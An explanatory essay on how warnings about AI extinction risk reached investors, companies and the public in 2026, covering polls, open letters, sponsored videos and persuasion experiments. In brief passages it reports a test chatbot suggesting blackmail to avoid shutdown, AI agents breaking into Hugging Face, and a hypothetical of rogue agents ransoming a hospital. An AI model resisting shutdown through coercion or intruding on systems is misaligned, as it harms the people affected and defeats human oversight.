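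A developer can consistently want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone. But a developer who reasons this way is claiming that its own decision, like the retailer's, makes little difference to the danger. That claim is much less plausible for one of the few companies at the frontier than for a retailer. Its plausibility depends on how quickly a rival would take Anthropic's place if Anthropic stopped, and on whether that rival would be more careless. Investors have an obvious interest in the answer that lets the company keep growing.

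### How investors and insurers responded

Some investors focused on what Anthropic's warning of existential risk meant for its revenue. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow.

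The shares sold easily. Anthropic priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and increased the number on sale from 825 million to about 980 million. They began trading on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

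This doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warning. As thezvi remarks, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Shares in any other company would do no better, so someone who accepts Amodei's estimate has no financial reason to buy those instead. Investors had also known his views for years, so the price would already have reflected them. Buying shares wouldn't let investors make Anthropic more careful, because its seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote.

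Insurers could be a more demanding audience, since they have to pay for disasters short of extinction. Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Losses are harder to cover when many customers suffer them at once. Suppose (again with invented figures) that an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about 10 claims a year and will rarely pay more than 20, or $200 million. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same model and would all be hit by the same failure, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion bill. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

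An insurer that understood this could charge more, exclude AI losses or require safeguards. Customers would notice any of these sooner than an essay about extinction. But the statement about capacity is not evidence of how insurers see the risk, because it comes from Anthropic, which needs the insurance and has its own reasons to list every possible gap.

### Whether warnings change what companies do

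Many companies have been slow to adopt AI. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, written the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes this partly to caution and partly to terrible recruitment.

Disappointing results are another explanation. The accountancy firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in autumn 2025, and 56% said they had seen no significant financial benefit from AI, according to BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026). They answered months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain their lack of enthusiasm. The same article cites a survey by a rival firm, EY, in which only 3% of chief executives said their AI projects had fallen short of expectations. Both results could be true if expectations were low, but together they make it hard to tell how disappointed companies were.

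Evidence of new controls is limited too. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that only 245, about 8%, disclosed that their board had some role in overseeing AI (Morrison, 2026, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*). Other boards may oversee AI without saying so. The share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed expertise in AI rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with expertise in cybersecurity rose from 15% to 27%. This contrast suggests that companies recruit directors with expertise in a danger once they have seen it cost other companies money. Three-quarters of the chief executives in an IBM survey said they had a chief AI officer, but that person's main job may be to increase the company's use of AI.

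Some European companies describe more specific measures in The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026), where they present limits on data use and tighter controls as conditions for using generative AI more widely. These accounts are self-reported, and the measures deal with privacy, where European regulators can fine companies, so they don't show that the companies have heard warnings about superintelligence.

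By October 2026, executives had also heard about the summer's incidents. A survey by the accountancy firm KPMG found that 86% of chief executives were redesigning roles and team structures and 53% were planning staff cuts in some areas (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*). These changes more likely reflect what executives hope to gain from AI than what they fear from it.

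The clearest changes in conduct are at the AI developers. In late September, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and Sam Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share offering while safety risks were mounting. The Hugging Face break-in and the poor test results seem likelier causes of the decision to hold back the model than public warnings, because OpenAI had kept releasing models through years of such warnings. The warnings may still have mattered indirectly, by persuading the company to run such tests.

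Spending would be a better measure than statements, but little information about it is available. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with computing power and talent for limited funds, but it doesn't give an amount. It has separately said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during one sample week in July 2026. Without figures for earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether that share has risen or fallen as its chief executive's warnings have grown stronger.

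## Which public figures have warned about AI, and who heard them?

People thinking of buying Anthropic's shares had a reason to read its warnings, but most people don't look for warnings about AI and hear them from whoever is in the news. In 2014 the best-known warnings came from famous people who didn't build AI systems. By 2023 some of the field's most eminent researchers were also giving warnings, and in 2026 employees of the frontier developers drew the most attention.

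### Hawking, Musk and the first open letter

In October 2014, Elon Musk took questions at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Asked about AI, he said it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and suggested some national or international regulation. News outlets soon reported his remarks to a much larger audience.

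That December, the BBC asked Stephen Hawking about new software that helped him type by predicting his next words. He said simple forms of AI had proved very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He thought such a system could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. He was speaking to the general public and didn't ask them to do anything.

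In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter that both men signed, along with many AI researchers. Its wording was much milder. It recommended research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The attached list of research questions suggests that the signatories were writing mainly for other researchers and potential funders. Musk soon gave FLI $10 million for grants. The letter doesn't mention extinction, but some headlines presented it as a promise to protect mankind from machines, so people who read only those headlines got a more alarming message than the one the researchers had signed. The press also published rebuttals from researchers such as Andrew Ng.

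### Three warnings in the spring of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a second, much more specific letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. A person worried about any one of these could sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many signatories feared extinction.

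Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, warned of its dangers in an interview that the *New York Times* published on May 1. He had left Google after a decade there. He said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He also worried about false images and text, and about jobs. When readers took the interview as an attack on Google, he replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and that Google had acted responsibly.

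The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, released on May 30, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. So the statement was partly a message to other experts, who might have kept quiet because they thought they were alone. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed FLI's letter in March. Signing was probably easier for these company heads because the statement doesn't call for anyone to stop training a model.

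### Signatories from outside technology

On October 22, 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, joined by Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people added their names. The proposed ban went further than a six-month pause, and making public support a condition for lifting it gave ordinary readers a role.

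Campaigners kept up this approach in 2026. Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. But these allies don't necessarily share the most extreme fears of the people who recruited them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

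Sanders and Bannon were also the main speakers at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington that September. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders told the audience that a handful of the richest people in the world were making virtually all the decisions about AI, and that the public had almost no say. Those remarks were more about billionaires than about the risk of humans losing control of AI.

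### The insiders of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He gave his warning to *The Wall Street Journal*, posted it on social media, and appeared on CNN the same day, so he was addressing the general public. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said many of his colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

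Other insiders supported him within a day. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right and that Turner's own "day job" had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He saw several ways AI could go badly, called the pace "frankly terrifying", and said no single company or country could solve the problem.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but qualified this by saying that "the risk from present models is low". Reuters' account of its September poll repeats the estimate without the qualification. By October, Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* had attributed the estimate to Anthropic itself, making one scientist's opinion look like the company's official position. The same article reports that Coxon warned AI could kill everyone by 2030,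 but doesn't mention that he was describing his colleagues' fears.

Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned. He called for slower development of the most advanced models and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sam Altman endorsed the plan. Anyone could read the essay, but Amodei most needed to convince rival companies and governments, because a general slowdown depends on them. Employees of AI companies also signed a similarly titled letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Hinton briefed Congress.

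Two more insiders published warnings on October 3. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants, with enough backup that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. His example, a group of rogue agents holding a hospital's computers for ransom, is easier to picture than extinction. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. In *Time*, Geoffrey Irving complained that the recent warnings understated the danger. He repeated his estimate of about a 50% chance that everyone dies, and wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

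Ten days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter written mainly for governments and AI developers. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and register serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He considers the recent incidents engineering failures, not signs of existential risk. But the proposals would make sense even if he is right, because engineers also use containment and incident reports to prevent ordinary failures.

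### How many people heard

The fullest evidence about who heard the September warnings is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, conducted online over four days ending on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. The other main results, which have a margin of error of 3 points, were:

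- 55% thought that slowing down AI development would be a good thing, and 13% a bad thing.
- 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 11% a positive one.
- 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.
- 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, which 23% preferred.

Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

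The 39% was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Half of the respondents weren't sure whether AI was good or bad for society, or didn't answer, and about a third gave no view on a slowdown. Many people had apparently heard the news without making up their minds about it.

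The 69% probably overstates attention, because people like to seem well informed and "followed" can mean anything from reading Amodei's essay to glimpsing a headline. The political scientist Markus Prior compared how often Americans said they watched the evening news in 2000 with Nielsen's audience figures, and found that the self-reports were about three times too high on average. A question about one big story may be less prone to this, but the effect can still be large. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 40% of those who hadn't followed the story said they had. If *t* is the true share who followed it, then *t* + 0.4 × (1 − *t*) = 0.69, which makes *t* about 48%. Pollsters can estimate the exaggeration by also asking about a made-up news story and counting how many people claim to have followed it.

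The question was also about companies calling for a slowdown. A person could have followed that news because of its effect on technology shares without ever hearing of Coxon or his fear of extinction. So even if the 69% figure were accurate, it would not measure how many people heard the extinction warning.

View counts on social media exaggerate attention much more. Posts by Coxon and a colleague collected hundreds of millions of views, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. Social networks generally count a view when a post appears on a screen, even if the person scrolls past it, and one person can account for many views. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the posts got 300 million views, an average of six per person, and that half of the people who saw them were American adults. If a quarter of those 25 million Americans read what Coxon had written,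 he reached about 6 million of them this way, or a little over 2% of American adults. Television and newspapers would have reached many others, but adding up the audiences would count some people more than once.

Actions that take some effort are better evidence of interest. Views of the Wikipedia article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, a record for the page. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, said his publisher told him the book had sold more copies on the day after Coxon's resignation than in a usual week. Palisade Research, which normally relies on grants, received several individual donations that week, one for $40,000. But the people who read the article or bought the book may be a tiny share of the population. If the article normally gets 3,000 views a day (an invented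 figure), ten times as many would be 30,000, or about one view for every 9,000 American adults.

### From the news to the dinner table

Soares, who had been warning about extinction for years, said the message "never broke containment until now". Daniel Roher, an Oscar-winning director, had expected his documentary *The AI Doc* to have more effect than it did when it came out in March 2026, to mixed reviews. In the week Coxon resigned, friends and relatives started calling Roher to ask how worried they should be.

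One explanation is that the warning seemed to come from everywhere at once. Jimmy Kimmel discussed it on late-night television, and the singer Sheryl Crow and the actor Matt Damon commented on it. When members of a Bible study group in Miami questioned their minister about AI, a worship leader told him that it felt different because it was all over the press and no longer "an isolated thing". This fits McCombs and Shaw's work on agenda-setting, which found that people's priorities tracked the total amount of coverage. But the summer's incidents had already made AI a bigger story, so an identical resignation a year earlier might have attracted little interest.

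Many people heard about Coxon's warning from someone they knew. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats to support her view that people trust AI too much. A few friends agreed with her, but others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend". Katz's two-step flow allows for both reactions. Lucas also changed the message, from Coxon's accusation that two companies were reckless to advice that her friends use AI less.

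The warning also reached lawmakers through their constituents. At his daughter's hockey game, two parents asked Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, what was going on. Some companies reacted too. The head of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, said about half of his customers raised worries about AI in that week's calls. The warning was about extinction, but these customers worried about errors such as an injection with the wrong drug, and took it as a reason to check their own systems.

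Others heard the warning and were unmoved. Sean Byrnes, who coaches technology executives, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event that Thursday, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously. Some allies of the Trump administration suggested that safety non-profits had coordinated Coxon's exit to win favourable regulation. Coxon said he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response.

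These stories come from a few dozen people whom reporters chose because they had something to say about AI. The stories show some of the ways people heard the warning, but not how common each way was.

### Differences by age and party

Reuters' report gives the 69% only for adults as a whole, so it doesn't show whether young people or Democrats were more likely to have followed the news. Other polls from that autumn show which groups were more worried, but a group may worry more because more of its members heard the warnings, because they found them more convincing, or because they were already uneasy about AI.

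In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65% of Americans under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Young people may see more warnings on social media. They may also be thinking about jobs, since they are starting their careers.

The party differences are larger on extinction. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that this division is new. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the share was 44% among conservatives and 61% among liberals. Conservatives probably heard at least some warnings in those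 three years, since Bannon and Beck were giving some of them, but they also heard Trump call the warnings a "hoax".

Republicans were also less worried about AI in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports another October poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties still thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control.

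Few people put extinction first. In the ABC poll, 33% of all adults saw a high risk of it, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for the loss of many jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. When he talked about machines killing people, he mentioned *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that". He had known of the danger from that 1984 film long before Hinton or Coxon warned of it.

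All of these polls cover only Americans. Most of the companies and many of the public figures involved are based in the United States, so the polls are a poor guide to how many people elsewhere heard the same warnings.

### Paying for an audience

Some campaigners have changed strategy and now pay people who already have an audience to spread their message, instead of relying on news coverage. For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants aimed at elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That work placed people in AI companies, universities and government, but reached few members of the public directly. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, calls the result a "massive awareness gap".

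ControlAI has sponsored videos by established YouTube creators, including an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science programme. FLI has funded 30 projects since starting a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, based in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work instead of catastrophe. One of the creators had previously made videos about romance novels, and others about climate change. Sponsored videos often leave out the direst forecasts.

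The numbers of views explain why campaigners like this approach.

| What people watched on YouTube | Views |
|---|---|
| Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million |
| The trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
| The *SciShow* episode that ControlAI sponsored | 1.8 million |
| Another paid collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 |

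A single paid collaboration got about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel. Creators' audiences also differ from the people who would seek out a campaign group. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, says about 70% of her audience are women and many of her viewers are from the African diaspora. She mostly covers AI and work, and thinks her viewers might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety.

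But views measure how attractive a video looks at least as much as how many people absorb its message. Spartz's video was about a test in which a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down. It got few views at first. Then he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video became a hit, though the experiment was no more worrying than before. Creators who learn from such results will choose the most frightening accurate detail they can find, and viewers may mistake it for the main finding.

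Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research practised explaining AI risk to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He found that technical terms meant nothing to them, but that they asked to hear more when he said "I think we might all die". A conversation leaves time for questions, which a short video doesn't.

A creator may also disagree with the sponsor. Green said that he wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who trust him might be swayed more by that remark than by the episode ControlAI paid for. But a creator who is free to disagree is more believable than one reading a script, and Green has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship.

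The campaigns have drawn criticism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the suspected attacker's name had posted about Soares's book, though that alone doesn't show that the book led to the attack. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit for AI fairness and accountability, objects to the spending on both sides. She thinks it has led policymakers to treat AI safety as a cause to join or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry are also paying to influence the debate, so people who see a sponsored warning about AI may well see a sponsored rebuttal too.

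## Does hearing a warning change what people believe or do?

The polls of autumn 2026 show who was worried, but not whether warnings made them worried. Experiments can test that, and they suggest that reading about extinction makes people slightly more likely to believe in the danger. Reading about it seems to do little to get most people to act, at least in experiments from before the summer of 2026.

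### What headlines about extinction do to beliefs

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A comparison group read nothing, while every other participant read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing style.

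In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, as if about one reader in four had moved up a point. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 points. When the same people answered on a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

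The warnings had a small effect on the beliefs of people who had just read them. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up weeks later, so the effect may have faded, as the effect of a trusted name did in the Yale study.

The experiments also tested whether reading about extinction made people care less about harms that AI causes today, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In the third experiment, every group rated these present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. The existential headlines had no consistent effect on ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of 5.

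In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment, which had a larger sample, found a rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error works out at about 0.3 points, so the result is consistent with a drop of up to 0.2 points but not one of 0.42. This suggests that warnings about extinction reduce people's other worries only slightly, if at all.

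### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi were testing a common complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* which says that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and calls for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected such complaints from the press and set out the reasoning behind them step by step. On their reconstruction, talk about existential risk has four effects:

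- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies get to frame public discussion around the future.
- Politicians write bills about systems that may exist one day.

If all this happens, the argument concludes, the talk distracts from the harm that AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as people talked more about extinction, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. On the second point, they note that besides executives, the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement include academics and politicians, many of whom have no company to protect. One of the paper's seven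 authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

The four effects concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, none of whom Hoes and Gilardi surveyed. They could all occur without ordinary readers ceasing to care about biased software. In the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who is worried about existential risk concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

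A person can worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but a regulator with money for one more salary has to choose between an expert on loss of control and someone who can audit hiring software, and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days. Lawmakers seem to be aware of this. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. To find out whether such fears do distract policymakers, someone would have to compare grant records, job advertisements and committee timetables from before and after the big warnings, because even a large survey of the public can't answer that question.

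The two causes don't always have to compete for resources. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and could also cover a chatbot that harms a child. They compete more for expertise, because few people who know how to test a model for deception also know how a benefits office uses an algorithm.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares had about an hour with an audience at Harvard, compared with the couple of minutes it takes to read five headlines. He summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are better placed to understand human values.

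*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, describes a public event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares express as a rise from 50% to 70%.

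The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people answered in ranges and the median can only move a whole range at a time. 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. How much people's answers changed depended a lot on how much they said they already knew about the subject.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in points |
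|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it is safer to conclude that the experts did not become more worried than that the event made them less worried. People also reported their prior knowledge only at the end. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might have reported knowing less than they would have an hour earlier.

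People who spend an evening on a book with that title are presumably more open to its argument than most. Before Soares began, they already put the risk at about even odds, and 93% of the 89 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their response is therefore a poor guide to how a random group of adults would react.

Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group. Some of the shift could have come from having an hour to think about the question, or from politeness towards the speaker, though the answers were anonymous. Forty people who completed the first survey do not appear among the matched answers, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The speaker whose persuasiveness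 was being tested co-wrote the paper.

Even so, politeness doesn't easily explain why newcomers' stated views changed so much more than those of people who knew the subject well. The evening probably persuaded some newcomers. This fits Field's experiment, in which machine-learning researchers' views hardly changed.

### Why people disagreed in 2023

Agreement with a warning can be widespread without meaning much. In 2023, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then put the statement to a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed, and asked people to explain their answers.

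The most common explanation, from 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and one wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Another 23.4%, or only about 7% of the whole sample, rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of them thought AI was dangerous in other ways, such as in the hands of governments. A further 21.6% said AI wasn't a threat yet. One respondent concluded that the danger was far off because Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages.

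People gave these answers when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Anyone making the Siri argument in 2026 would have to account for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The objection about priorities has probably held up better, because improvements in AI don't make nuclear war less serious. The Center's statement may have prompted that objection by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI.

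People are also much less likely to bring up AI on their own than to agree with a statement about it. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, concludes that campaigners mainly need to persuade people that the issue is extremely important, because large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast.

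### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages might turn concern into action. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to engage the public on AI risk. Of the other two, one works at the agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The authors take existential risk seriously and say it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

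In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

Messages about jobs scored best, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

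Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents to choose between messages, not to act on them, so their method can't show that abstract risks fail to mobilise people, as they conclude. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages would have mobilised people, or if none would. The paper also describes focus groups in which people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, since they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore mobilise fewer people than its score suggests.

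Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist making its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored around zero. Better-written messages about extinction might likewise have scored higher. But the authors found that theme mattered more than style, and extinction ranked low across many groups, which makes bad luck with three messages a less convincing explanation.

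### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death, and when reminded of it they defend the beliefs they already hold. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but a person who has seen one doubling and expects the same increase every four months will predict only fourfold growth. Warnings about AI systems that improve themselves depend on this kind of growth, so they can sound far-fetched. The third is that people engage more with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

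The message test didn't measure any of these explanations, and the first is hard to reconcile with the results. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The story of Adam Raine, the teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot, is also a reminder of death, and the authors say the public responded to such stories with great interest. They answer a similar objection about nuclear war by saying that people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many alive in the 1980s remembered bombed cities. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the third explanation and makes the first look unnecessary.

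The paper's other evidence comes from search trends. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the Center for AI Safety's statement, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the first international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots were in the news. The timing suggests that those stories made people curious about regulation when experts' warnings had not. Still, a person who has read a one-sentence statement on extinction may have no reason to search for the phrase, and someone who searches for "AI regulation" may never ask a representative for it. The pattern may also not have lasted, since views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk jumped after Jacob Coxon resigned.

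### Social Change Lab's trial

The strongest evidence on action comes from a randomised trial in Britain. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, registered its plans in advance and published the results in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers compared how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

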